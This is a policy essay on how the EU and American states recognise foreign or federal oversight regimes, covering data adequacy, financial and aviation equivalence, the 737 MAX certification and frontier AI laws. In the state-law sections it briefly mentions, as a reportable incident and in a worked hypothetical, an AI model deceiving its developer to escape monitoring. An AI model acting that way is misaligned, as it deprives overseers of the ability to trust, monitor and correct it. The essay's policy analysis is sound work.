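The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules beyond Europe the Brussels effect. The rules can spread through companies or governments. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, cites Apple and Google as companies that adopted the GDPR's standards worldwide, partly because they could not easily separate European data from the rest. He cites California's 2018 privacy act and Brazil's privacy law as examples of the effect on governments.

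California and China must have had reasons other than access to European data for borrowing from EU privacy law. Privacy Shield was in force when California passed its act, so American companies could already receive European data, and the act did nothing to improve their access. China gave people GDPR-like rights against companies in 2021 but put no restraints on the government's use of data, which made an adequacy decision very unlikely.

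Adequacy thus seems to have had a narrower effect than the GDPR itself. It gave governments a reason to fix defects the Commission had identified, such as a weak regulator, while the GDPR served as a model for many more countries, including those with no prospect of an adequacy decision.

### Why the pull may be weaker for AI

In August 2022, two years before the AI Act became law, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) forecast that parts of the Act would spread abroad through both companies and governments. It predicted that large American companies would offer some EU-compliant products worldwide, because maintaining two versions is expensive. It also predicted that other governments would copy some of the rules, especially those for high-risk systems such as medical devices and software for managing workers.

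So far the forecast about governments looks too optimistic. In a comparison for CEPA, a Washington think tank, Anda Bologa found in about mid-2025 that only Canada and Brazil were drafting frameworks similar to the EU's, while Peru had passed laws that echoed it. But Canada's bill had already lapsed in January 2025, when parliament was prorogued, and Brazil's had passed the Senate but not the lower house. South Korea adopted some of the EU's language with much lighter duties, and Britain, Japan, Singapore and Switzerland chose other approaches. Vietnam has since passed a law that sorts AI systems by risk, so the EU still has some influence, but its approach to AI has not yet spread the way its privacy laws did.

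Bologa attributes the AI Act's slow adoption abroad partly to its complexity and the cost of compliance before a product reaches the market. Politics has also mattered. Crum describes American pressure against the EU's digital rules and notes that the Commission considered pausing the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, which did little to encourage other countries to copy them. Crum also argues that privacy laws could build on established ideas about rights, whereas regulators are still unsure which AI risks matter most and how to control them. In August 2025 he thought it was too early to judge whether the Act would spread, and countries were also slow to copy the EU's privacy rules.

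The AI Act offers foreign governments no equivalent of adequacy. Siegmann and Anderljung cited adequacy decisions as an example of how the EU rewards countries for adopting similar rules, but they thought equivalence clauses were unlikely for AI. Without such a clause, a developer must satisfy the Act itself, however strict its home country's law is. A government that copies the Act gives its companies no advantage in Europe beyond some familiarity with the rules.

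The EU could add an equivalence clause, but it would attract fewer countries than adequacy does. Almost every economy has hotels, banks and online shops that handle Europeans' data, so even Uruguay had a reason to seek an adequacy decision. Few countries have companies that build frontier AI, and most of the leading companies are in the United States and China, which are powerful enough economically to resist EU pressure. The United States could also seek recognition through a trade deal, as it did with Argentina, without changing its own law.

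## 2011 to 2021: recognition of foreign supervision in finance and aviation

Foreign banks, stock exchanges and aircraft makers also want access to the EU market, and the EU lets many of them rely on the supervision they already have at home. In one way, these arrangements are closer to AI safety than adequacy is, because they are mainly meant to prevent financial crises and plane crashes, whereas adequacy protects individual rights.

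### Equivalence in financial regulation

Under a financial equivalence decision, EU authorities accept a foreign firm's compliance with its home country's rules in place of compliance with the EU's. The European Commission makes these decisions sector by sector, so a country can be equivalent for one purpose and not for another. In 2019, for example, Argentina gained equivalence under the rules on how much capital EU banks must hold but lost it for credit rating agencies. The Commission's *Equivalence in the area of financial services* (2019), which sets out its method, counts around 40 legal provisions that allow equivalence decisions and more than 280 decisions covering over 30 countries.

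Foreign rules may differ from the EU's, but the Commission requires the rules and their supervision to achieve the same results in full. It demands stronger assurances from countries whose markets EU firms use heavily, because a mistake there would do more damage. *Third country equivalence in EU banking and financial regulation* (Deslandes, Dias and Magnus, 2019), written for the European Parliament, noted that the Commission's statement did not specifically address Brexit but did set out this tougher treatment of "high-impact" countries, a description that plainly fitted the United Kingdom.

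A country that meets every criterion still has no right to a decision, or even to an assessment. The Commission calls its decisions "unilateral and discretionary" and also considers matters such as sanctions, money laundering and tax. It can limit a decision's duration or scope and can withdraw it at short notice, because a transition period is optional.

The EU's three supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, monitor approved countries and report on them confidentially each year. The insurance authority has carried out an on-site assessment in Bermuda. The Commission can open a review solely because a foreign supervisor is slow to share information.

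The Commission has never removed a country from the adequacy list on its own initiative, but in July 2019 it repealed five financial equivalence decisions. The EU had tightened its rules on credit rating agencies in 2013, and Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore decided that too little business was at stake to justify changing their laws. Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico and the United States kept their status. The repeals show that the Commission can hold friendly governments to a higher standard after the EU raises its own, though this case was easy because the five countries did not much mind.

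### The dispute over clearing houses

Losing or lacking equivalence matters far more for clearing houses. A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller of a financial contract, so that if one goes bankrupt, the other still gets paid. It protects itself by collecting collateral, known as margin. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments made banks send many more contracts through clearing houses. This reduced the risk of one bank bringing down another, but made the failure of a clearing house more dangerous.

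EU banks could use an American clearing house to meet this obligation only if the European Commission found American regulation equivalent and the EU's securities markets authority then recognised the clearing house. The Commission and the American regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), negotiated for more than three years, mostly about the collateral, or margin, that clearing houses had to collect. For futures, the EU required enough collateral to cover two days of losses, and the United States required enough for one. But American clearing houses had to collect collateral on each customer's position separately, whereas European ones could offset customers' positions against each other. Either method could produce more collateral, depending on what the customers held, so a test based on outcomes did not settle the argument.

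The CFTC's *The U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the European Commission* (2016) announced a compromise on 10 February. American clearing houses that wanted EU recognition would use the two-day standard for their members' own futures positions and keep the American method for customers. Katten Muchin Rosenman's *European Commission Adopts Equivalence Decision in Regards to US CFTC-Registered CCPs* (2016) explains that the clearing houses could apply for recognition after the European Commission adopted its equivalence decision on 15 March.

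The Commission was too optimistic when it promised compliance "with only one set of rules" in its announcement, reprinted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *European Commission adopts equivalence decision for central counterparties (‘CCPs’) in USA* (2016). CFTC staff proposed to accept only a majority of EU requirements as comparable, and the law firm Gibson Dunn (2016) asked which ones were not comparable. The firm added that a European clearing house with American customers would normally still have to register with the CFTC.

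The EU has since become less willing to depend on foreign supervisors for the most important clearing houses. Under changes agreed in 2019, it can impose its own requirements on a foreign clearing house whose failure could threaten the EU's financial stability. As a last resort, it can require the clearing house to serve EU firms through a company authorised in the EU. Many people similarly depend on a few frontier AI developers, so a government might reasonably accept foreign supervision of smaller developers but want to examine the largest ones itself.

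### The Swiss stock exchange

EU investment firms must trade many shares either inside the EU or on a foreign exchange that the Commission considers equivalent. In December 2017 the Commission recognised the Swiss exchanges, but only for a year. The Commission made an extension depend on progress towards a separate agreement on EU–Swiss relations, according to the Brussels think tank Bruegel. That agreement was meant to replace 120 bilateral deals, according to the International Bar Association's *Brexit*. The two sides disagreed about matters such as wage protection for Swiss workers and the free movement of EU citizens.

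In December 2018 the Commission extended its equivalence decision for the Swiss stock exchange by six months. On 18 June 2019 it judged progress on the wider agreement "insufficient", as Agence Europe's *Commission refuses to extend equivalence for Swiss stock exchange at present* reports, and twelve days later it let the decision lapse. The Swiss Bankers Association's *Viability of Swiss stock exchange infrastructure protected* (2019) insisted that Switzerland had long met all the requirements. The bankers had an interest in saying so, but the Commission's stated objection was to the treaty talks, not to how Switzerland supervised its exchange.

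Switzerland had prepared a countermeasure. From 1 July it barred trading venues in the EU from dealing in certain Swiss shares, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Finance's *FDF activates protective measure to protect stock exchange infrastructure* (2019). The ban looks like retaliation, and it also kept European investors trading in Zurich. The EU restriction did not apply to foreign shares that were no longer regularly traded in the EU, so once the EU venues stopped trading the Swiss shares, EU firms could lawfully buy them in Switzerland.

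Few industries could find such an easy workaround. If an AI developer's home country lost recognition because of a dispute over, say, fishing rights, the developer could do nothing to regain it, even though its models would be no more dangerous than before. Recognition would also become a poor signal of safety, because nobody outside the negotiations could tell whether a country had lost it because of weak supervision or an unrelated dispute.

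### The 2011 aviation safety agreement

Aviation authorities work together much more closely. An authority has to certify the design of a new type of aircraft before an airline can fly it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this for American manufacturers and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for European ones. A manufacturer that wants to sell in the other market needs a second approval there, called validation.

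The *Agreement Between the United States of America and the European Community*, signed in 2008, reduces the work of validation. It entered into force on 1 May 2011, delayed largely by a dispute over repair station inspections, according to Agence Europe's *Entry into force of EU-US safety standards agreement on 1 May*. Each side accepts the other's findings that a product meets the agreed standards, but it does not have to accept the other's rules, which the agreement treats only as "sufficiently compatible". The two authorities mainly assess each other's competence, since EASA has to trust the FAA's finding that, for example, a wing has passed a test.

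The agreement also covers certification work that both authorities delegate to outside engineers, including manufacturers' own employees. Each side recognised the other's existing delegation system and agreed to give these engineers' findings the same validity as the authority's own.

The FAA's *Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, a consolidated text of the agreement's certification annex, describes how the authorities maintain trust. They began with confidence-building exercises. They can take part in each other's quality audits, read the resulting reports and get access to the companies that the other supervises. If trust weakens, they have several options:

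- If one authority doubts the other's technical competence, the two must consult and propose an action plan with corrective measures.
- Either side can act immediately against a safety risk, but must inform the other within 15 days.
- If consultations fail, either side can stop accepting the disputed findings 30 days after giving notice. Approvals granted earlier remain valid.
- Either side can end the whole agreement with 60 days' notice.

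Over time the authorities tried to reduce the second check. Amendments based on a 2016 plan limited the validating authority to eight working hours on the simplest new designs. For many of the more complex approvals, it could carry out no more than a quarter of the steps it would take in its own certification. The authorities were to measure progress partly by how few hours the validating authority spent.

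### What EASA accepted on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing applied in 2012 for approval of the 737 MAX, an update of an aircraft first certified in 1967. The new version had larger engines and handled differently, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle at which the plane met the air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

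The FAA had left most of the certification work to Boeing, whose engineers were eventually responsible for 87% of it, including the plans that covered MCAS. That figure comes from an audit by the US Transportation Department's inspector general, reported in Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) adds that Boeing did not submit certification documents on later changes to MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had too few experienced specialists, and there were signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who certified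 the plane on the FAA's behalf.

EASA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017, the same month as the FAA. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains that the agency had concentrated on the new features pointed out to it, such as the engines, the cockpit displays and the electronically controlled wing spoilers. Nobody had adequately presented MCAS to it as new or critical. EASA relied on the FAA, the FAA relied on Boeing, and the agreement gave the findings of Boeing's engineers the same weight as the FAA's own.

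A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual, and EASA adopted the order the same day. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March. EASA suspended all 737 MAX flights in Europe on 12 March without waiting for the FAA, which had certified the plane and grounded it a day later.

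### EASA's own review

EASA told the FAA on 1 April 2019 that it would conduct its own review of the design. It examined the whole flight control system, flew its own tests, ran simulator sessions, and audited Boeing and the supplier of the flight control computer. Its director, Patrick Ky, said that EASA had "started from scratch" (Aviation Today, 2021).

The review found problems beyond MCAS. Damage to one bundle of wires could have moved the tail's stabiliser without a command from the pilots, so EASA required Boeing to separate the wires. When EASA's pilots simulated certain failures, some results differed from those in Boeing's documents. EASA also imposed limits of its own, including a ban on a type of precision approach. Boeing had not suitably tested how sensor failures would affect such approaches, so EASA ran its own simulator tests, whose results did not fully meet its regulatory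 objective. EASA cleared the aircraft on 27 January 2021, after the American, Brazilian and Canadian authorities.

EASA's own report makes it doubtful that EASA would have prevented the crashes by trusting the FAA less. In the original validation, EASA had specifically looked at how pilots would handle unreliable airspeed readings and whether the wiring followed the rules. In the second review, it found that the airspeed procedure gave pilots far too much to do and that the wiring near the stabiliser did not comply. So EASA had missed defects in two areas that it chose to examine. A second authority with limited time can repeat the first one's mistakes, especially if it works from the same documents.

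Delegation may not have been the root of the problem either. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that most aviation authorities delegate work to industry and that even extensive delegation can be safe under proper oversight. Democratic staff at the House of Representatives blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Their report for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), also notes that Boeing and the FAA both suggested the plane had complied with FAA regulations. If they were largely right, a foreign authority that checked only whether the FAA had applied its rules correctly would still have approved a dangerous aircraft. AI regulators face a greater risk of this because their rules are newer and probably omit more of the ways a model can fail.

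### How much trust changed

Ky told the European Parliament in January 2021 that EASA had become less and less involved in projects approved by the FAA. "We have stopped this trend", he said, promising more independent reviews of American designs. Bloomberg's *Europe Pledges Full Scrutiny of US Jets as Max Signoff Nears* (2021) reported that the change would also apply to Canadian and Brazilian aircraft, although neither country's authority had originally certified the 737 MAX design. EASA later took a more independent line on Boeing's next large jet, the 777X, according to *Ky*, an interview with him by Flottau and Broderick.

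EASA could increase its own checks without either side suspending or ending the agreement, and it later began to relax them. At a joint conference in June 2025, regulators discussed ways to make more approvals eligible for the lighter procedure (EASA, 2025). Ky's successor, Florian Guillermet, told Reuters in March 2026 that the two authorities were working as "trustful partners" again (Hepher and Plucinska, 2026). Two months earlier, President Trump had threatened to withdraw certification from Canadian business jets unless Canada approved several American models. Aviation can thus face the kind of pressure that ended Swiss equivalence, though Guillermet responded that certification "has to remain a technical job".

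### Compared with adequacy

An aviation authority can check a foreign regulator's finding by testing the aircraft, but the Commission has no equivalent test for an adequacy decision. When EASA stopped trusting the FAA's conclusions, its own pilots test-flew the aircraft. The Commission can read American surveillance rules and question officials at most once a year, but it cannot enter an intelligence agency and watch analysts choose their targets. It also has no right to join the FTC's investigations or inspect certified companies in the United States. AI is closer to aviation because a regulator with access to a model can run its own tests. One proposal for recognising AI oversight borrows directly from aviation bodies.

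The aviation agreement also allows responses short of ending recognition. EASA grounded one type of aircraft while still accepting the FAA's other approvals. In data protection, national authorities can stop transfers to a single company, but a defect in American surveillance law affects every company that receives European data, and the Court of Justice twice had to strike down the whole arrangement for transfers to the United States.

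Adequacy's main advantage is that outsiders can challenge it. Max Schrems, a private individual, brought down two adequacy decisions. Passengers on the 737 MAX in 2018 had no comparable way to make EASA re-examine MCAS. Financial equivalence is also hard to contest, because the Commission has wide discretion and the yearly monitoring reports are confidential. The Commission has much less freedom with adequacy, because the GDPR sets the criteria and the Court of Justice strictly reviews how they are applied. The Commission would struggle to find a criterion that allowed it to end an adequacy decision because of a dispute over an unrelated treaty. It could put pressure on a government more quietly by giving the decision an expiry date, as it did for the United Kingdom, and then delaying the renewal.

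## 2023 to 2026: designs and laws for recognising another authority's AI oversight

The EU–US aviation agreement links two authorities that know each other well. Worldwide, aviation relies on a looser system run by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency that audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground an airline, but the FAA can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's supervision falls short of ICAO standards. China and the EU have related policies.

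*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes the same division of work for AI. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would judge how well countries oversee their AI developers, and governments would close their markets to countries that failed. The paper contains the fullest design so far for certifying AI oversight regimes. Its authors are mostly academics, and two are at Microsoft.

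### Certifying countries instead of companies

The IAIO would write minimum standards with national regulators, then check whether a country had put them into law and could reliably enforce them. Trager and colleagues expect it to look at results too, as the intergovernmental Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does when it assesses countries' efforts against money laundering. In 1998, the Article 29 Working Party similarly distinguished between the content of a country's privacy rules and their effect in practice.

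The proposal covers only civilian AI, excluding systems that states build for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. This would avoid disputes like the one over American surveillance, but it would also leave out some of the most dangerous uses.

The authors sketch one possible set of standards, under which every certified country would require three kinds of licence:

- **Models.** A developer would need a licence for any model above a computing threshold, for example 10^24 operations, a tenth of the AI Act's threshold. Before training, it would tell the regulator about its data, methods and hardware. The developer or an outside evaluator would assess the risks, and the regulator would control access to the finished model.
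- **Companies.** A company that trains such models would also need its own licence, which would depend on its security and its record of compliance.
- **Data centres.** The operator of a large data centre, for example one with more than 1,000 advanced chips, could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. It would have to account for its chips and report customers who train frontier models.

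If Chile wanted certification, it would pass a licensing law and show the IAIO that its regulator could enforce it. If Chile had too few specialists, it could ask the IAIO to monitor Chilean developers, but Chile would still have to impose any penalties itself. Countries with large AI industries would probably do all their own monitoring, partly to protect trade secrets, since a foreign inspector who checks whether a model is safe may also learn how to build one.

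This arrangement keeps most secrets within each country, but the IAIO would still need to know a good deal about the latest methods to write useful standards. A more efficient training method, for instance, could make a computing threshold obsolete, and the country where it was invented might not want to reveal it. Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which persuaded governments to share intelligence about nuclear programmes by restricting it to a few staff and punishing leaks. They accept that some governments would still refuse.

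### Closing markets to uncertified countries

Participating countries would ban imports of products if any AI in the supply chain came from an uncertified jurisdiction. They could also refuse to export advanced chips to those jurisdictions.

In the stronger version of the plan, a country would have to write these trade restrictions into its own law before the IAIO would certify it. Punishing a country that breaks an international agreement usually takes political effort, and each government would prefer to leave the job to others. Here the punishment would be automatic, and governments would have to make an effort to stop it. The drawback is that one large market's departure could set off others. According to the paper, this might reduce the agreement to its weaker form, in which the restrictions are voluntary, or end it altogether.

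The import ban would be hard to enforce because a customs officer could not tell by looking at a shirt whether it was designed with an uncertified model. The timber trade addresses this problem by tracking certified wood through every company that handles it, but a designer can use an AI model online without leaving any trace in the finished product. The ban would work better for direct access to a model, where the seller is known, and the chip controls would work better still because chips are physical goods.

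Weak enforcement could also create a legal problem. Trager and colleagues argue that the restrictions would probably be lawful under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, which allow countries to restrict trade to protect life and health or essential security. But a WTO panel may ask how much a measure contributes to its aim and whether a less restrictive one would work, and they say the answers depend on its design. A ban that customs officers cannot apply would contribute little to its aim. Sekine (2024), in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, is more doubtful and considers WTO rules as a whole poorly suited to AI.

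As evidence that the approach can work, the paper cites the fall in civil aviation accidents worldwide from 41 in 1944, the year ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of that fall. The paper's figures on money laundering are more relevant because they concern what countries did in response to outside assessment. In 2012, 36% of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations, and by 2022, 76% did. This suggests that assessments backed by economic pressure can change national laws. Whether money laundering has fallen as a result is much harder to establish, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote.

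### How the IAIO differs from an adequacy decision

Under the IAIO plan, member countries would agree on the standard, a separate organisation would assess whether it is met, and each government would decide only on the consequences. For adequacy, the EU both sets the standard and assesses whether other countries meet it. Dividing these roles should make certification harder to use as leverage in an unrelated dispute, the way the EU used its recognition of the Swiss stock exchange.

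Politics could still enter through the organisation's board. The paper suggests reserving seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, because they might otherwise stay out. Those countries would then help write the standards, although they have the most to lose from strict ones.

The penalty for failing would also be much harsher. Companies can still use standard contractual clauses without an adequacy decision, but the proposal has no contract or individual certificate that would let in a product from a developer in an uncertified country. A mistaken refusal would therefore do more harm than a mistaken refusal of adequacy, yet the design includes no body like the Court of Justice to correct it.

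The greatest obstacle is participation. If the United States or China stayed out, the other countries would have to either enforce the ban and lose access to many of the best models, or ignore it. Trager and colleagues therefore also consider a club of aligned countries that would set standards together. A club could start sooner and its members would share secrets more readily, but outsiders would have less reason to accept its standards as legitimate.

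Proposals for a direct AI counterpart to adequacy, in which one government unilaterally certifies another's oversight, seem rare. Christoph's common format for evaluation reports does not go that far.

A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, separate from the law that Illinois enacted in 2026, went further by including a deemed-compliance clause that referred to European rules. The clause covered developers that had already produced a safety protocol in a manner substantially similar to the bill's requirements. Such a developer would be deemed to comply with the corresponding part of the bill if it either entered an agreement with a federal agency or agreed to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice for general-purpose models.

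The bill would have accepted a developer's commitment to EU requirements without requiring any finding about how well the EU enforces them. It also referred to whatever requirements the EU had adopted, so Illinois might have had to accept a weaker European code without anyone in the state deciding that it was still good enough. An adequacy decision at least requires a named institution to keep checking whether the foreign protections are adequate.

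### What the EU's AI Act recognises

The AI Act has one provision that lets foreign bodies take part in its system, but only for high-risk AI, such as software in medical devices. Some high-risk systems need approval from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to check products against EU requirements. Under *Article 39*, as published on the European Commission's AI Act website, a testing body in a third country may do this work if the EU has concluded an agreement with that country and the body either meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensures an equivalent level of compliance.

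With such an agreement, a laboratory in Seoul could examine a Korean system that reads X-rays and approve it for sale in the EU. The laboratory would test the system against the EU's requirements, so the EU would be accepting a foreign tester's competence but not foreign rules. This is closer to the aviation agreement than to adequacy. The manufacturer would not need to use a European laboratory, but it would still have to fulfil all its duties under the Act.

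The need for an agreement may also delay its use. Sekine found in October 2024 that the EU did not promote AI governance in its free trade or digital economy agreements, although other countries were starting to add AI rules to theirs.

The Act has no similar provision for general-purpose models, including frontier AI. Article 39 is in the chapter on high-risk systems, and general-purpose models have their own chapter. Only the Commission, through its AI Office, supervises the developers of these models, and it has no power to accept supervision in California or Japan as a substitute.

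The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and appears to have left this unchanged. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes more use of equivalence, but only between the EU's own laws. If EU legislation on a type of product already gives equivalent protection, the Commission can limit the AI Act's overlapping requirements for that product. A high-risk system that meets the cybersecurity requirements of another EU regulation can also count as meeting the AI Act's. So far, the EU has excused companies from overlapping AI duties only where it wrote both laws.

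### Three American states and federal rules

American states wrote the first equivalence tests in frontier AI law. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and Illinois enacted SB 315 that July. Each law contains a deemed-compliance clause that lets developers meet certain state duties by following a federal rule.

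| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates the federal rule | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, after consulting the Attorney General |
| Is designation required? | Optional | Optional | Required if a federal rule qualifies |
| State duties that a federal rule can replace | Reporting of critical safety incidents | Reporting of critical safety incidents | Incident reporting, risk frameworks and independent audits |
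| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |

Critical safety incidents include a loss of control over a model, if that loss causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

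The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) sets two conditions for designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal rule's reporting standards must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require reports to California. If it stops meeting these conditions, the Office of Emergency Services must revoke the designation.

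After a designation, a developer that wants to use the federal route declares this to the state. It then counts as complying with California's reporting rules as long as it follows the federal rule. If it breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California law, and the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty. The penalty applies only to large developers, those whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, is above $500 million.

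New York's clause is nearly identical. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* mainly adds a requirement that developers who use the federal route send the state a copy of each incident report when they send it to the federal government.

Illinois went further because its law imposes more duties. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), it was the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Its clause extends to those audits. Its agency also has less discretion. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the agency must list on its website any federal rules that impose substantially equivalent or stricter requirements. A developer could plausibly complain if the agency overlooked a qualifying rule, whereas officials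 in California and New York need not designate any.

No state appears to have designated a federal rule yet. In September 2026, Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* still discussed designation as a possible step after future federal legislation or regulation. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, and only California's act was in force.

### How a designation would work

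Suppose Congress required developers to report critical safety incidents to a federal agency within ten days. California normally allows fifteen days, so its Office of Emergency Services could designate the federal rule as stricter. New York allows only 72 hours, so its office would probably have to reject the same rule. (Both states require a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the federal rule would need something similar.)

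Suppose a developer in San Francisco declares that it will use the federal route in California. It then discovers that one of its models has been deceiving the company's monitoring system, and reports this to the federal agency on the eighth day. The developer has complied with California law, although state officials may not have heard about the incident. Unless it also reported the incident to New York within 72 hours, it has broken that state's law.

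If the developer had waited until the twelfth day, it would have broken California law too, even though California's own deadline had not passed, because choosing the federal route made the shorter deadline binding. Self-certification under the Data Privacy Framework works similarly. The states' clauses also cover federal guidance documents, so a voluntary federal standard could become enforceable against any developer that chose to rely on it.

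Much also depends on the words "substantially equivalent", which neither California's nor New York's law defines. An official would have to decide whether a rule with a slightly later deadline but more detailed reports was good enough. "Adequate" was similarly vague before Schrems I. The American test should be easier to apply, at least for incident reports, because officials can compare deadlines and definitions line by line. Comparing audits or whole risk frameworks, as Illinois may have to, requires much more judgment.

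The Californian and New York tests cover what a federal rule requires, but not whether the federal agency reads the reports or punishes developers that fail to send them. The Commission could not lawfully approve a foreign privacy law on that basis. The omission matters less here because the state can still punish a developer that breaks the federal rule, provided it finds out about the breach. New York will have copies of the reports to check. California might receive none, and its officials could gradually lose the expertise they need to judge whether the federal rule still works, a risk New Zealand's business ministry identified in one-sided recognition generally.

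### Are these clauses a precedent for foreign recognition?

The clauses apply only to federal rules. California cannot use its clause to accept a report made under the EU's AI Act or under New York's law, even though the two state laws share most of their definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois acts as a de facto national standard, but a developer that follows one still has to satisfy the other two separately.

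The states' reasons for including the clauses also differ from a country's reasons for recognising a foreign regime. Federal law overrides state law, and the White House was urging Congress in March 2026 to displace state AI laws, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Even if Congress does not do so explicitly, a court may decide that a federal law leaves no room for a conflicting state one. Morrison Foerster calls the clauses a possible "safety valve" because they reduce such conflicts. A state that accepts compliance with federal rules is therefore partly protecting its own law. California has no similar reason to accept Japanese or European rules, which cannot override its own.

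The clauses are still useful drafting models. They give a named authority the power to decide, state the test, let each developer choose, and make a breach of the outside rule punishable at home. A legislature could extend them to foreign rules with a few changes. It should also copy New York's requirement to send reports to both authorities, because a state official can follow up on a missing report much more easily with a federal agency than with a foreign ministry. It would need to add a test of foreign enforcement too, because a state can punish a late report by itself but would struggle to check whether an audit in another country had been honest.

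### Looking for a common standard

Recognition would be easier if governments first agreed on what good oversight includes. The Article 29 Working Party had such agreements to draw on when it wrote its privacy principles.

Current diplomacy might eventually produce something similar for AI. Finland and Norway have an initiative on international oversight. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

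These subjects overlap with the duties in the American state laws, so the compact could provide a list of headings for an equivalence test. But a country could support incident disclosure in principle and still give developers a year to report. The California and New York laws share most of their text, yet California allows fifteen days and New York allows 72 hours. An international agreement would have to settle details like these, or at least set a minimum, to be useful for recognition.

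An agreed standard could influence American state law even if that law has no clause on foreign rules. California law requires large developers to explain how they incorporate international standards into their safety frameworks. The state's Department of Technology must also consider the thresholds in international standards when it recommends changes to the law's definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027.

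## A right that follows the data, and a risk that crosses borders

The American states could choose their own tests for recognising federal AI rules. The Commission has less freedom with personal data, because the Court of Justice derived the essential equivalence test from the Charter. If the EU wanted to recognise another country's oversight of frontier AI, it would have to decide whether a procedure built to protect a right can also manage a risk.

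### Different legal bases

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. It adopted the GDPR under Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which, like Article 8 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, gives everyone a right to the protection of their personal data. Parliament and the Council can rewrite the GDPR, but neither a rewrite nor an adequacy decision can reduce protection below what the Charter requires.

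The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) also cites Article 16, along with Article 114, which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that goods and services can move freely in the internal market. The preamble, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, limits Article 16 to rules that protect personal data, such as those on remote biometric identification, so the rules on frontier models rest on Article 114. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, cites only Article 114.

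The AI Act also aims for a high level of protection, so it is more than a trade law, but its drafters chose how much protection to require for each risk. The Act imposes almost no duties for a spam filter, many for software that ranks job applicants, and the heaviest duties for general-purpose models only if they pose systemic risk. A separate annex sets the criteria for designating such models, according to EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency. No treaty fixes the computing threshold of 10^25 operations, and the Commission can change it as the technology develops.

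The EU would therefore have more room to design an equivalence test for AI. It could ask for "comparable" protection, define comparability by results, or recognise a country's incident reporting without recognising its model testing. But a legislature under pressure in a trade dispute could also use that freedom to define equivalence so that a particular partner passed, and the Charter might give judges little reason to object.

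### Data going out, models coming in

An adequacy decision lets data go where European authorities have little power. A finding that a foreign AI safety regime is equivalent would instead concern models coming into the EU. If a hospital in Turin buys access to an American model, the AI Act applies to that model. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, explains that since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office can demand documents from the developer, test the model itself and request corrections.

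Recognising American oversight would mean giving up some of those powers, or at least agreeing not to use them routinely. The EU therefore needs an equivalence finding for AI less than it needs adequacy decisions, and it has more to lose from a careless one. It could correct some mistakes more easily, though. The AI Office could resume supervising a model that customers reach through the developer's servers, whereas nobody can recall personal data that a foreign agency has already copied. This advantage disappears if the developer has published the model for anyone to download.

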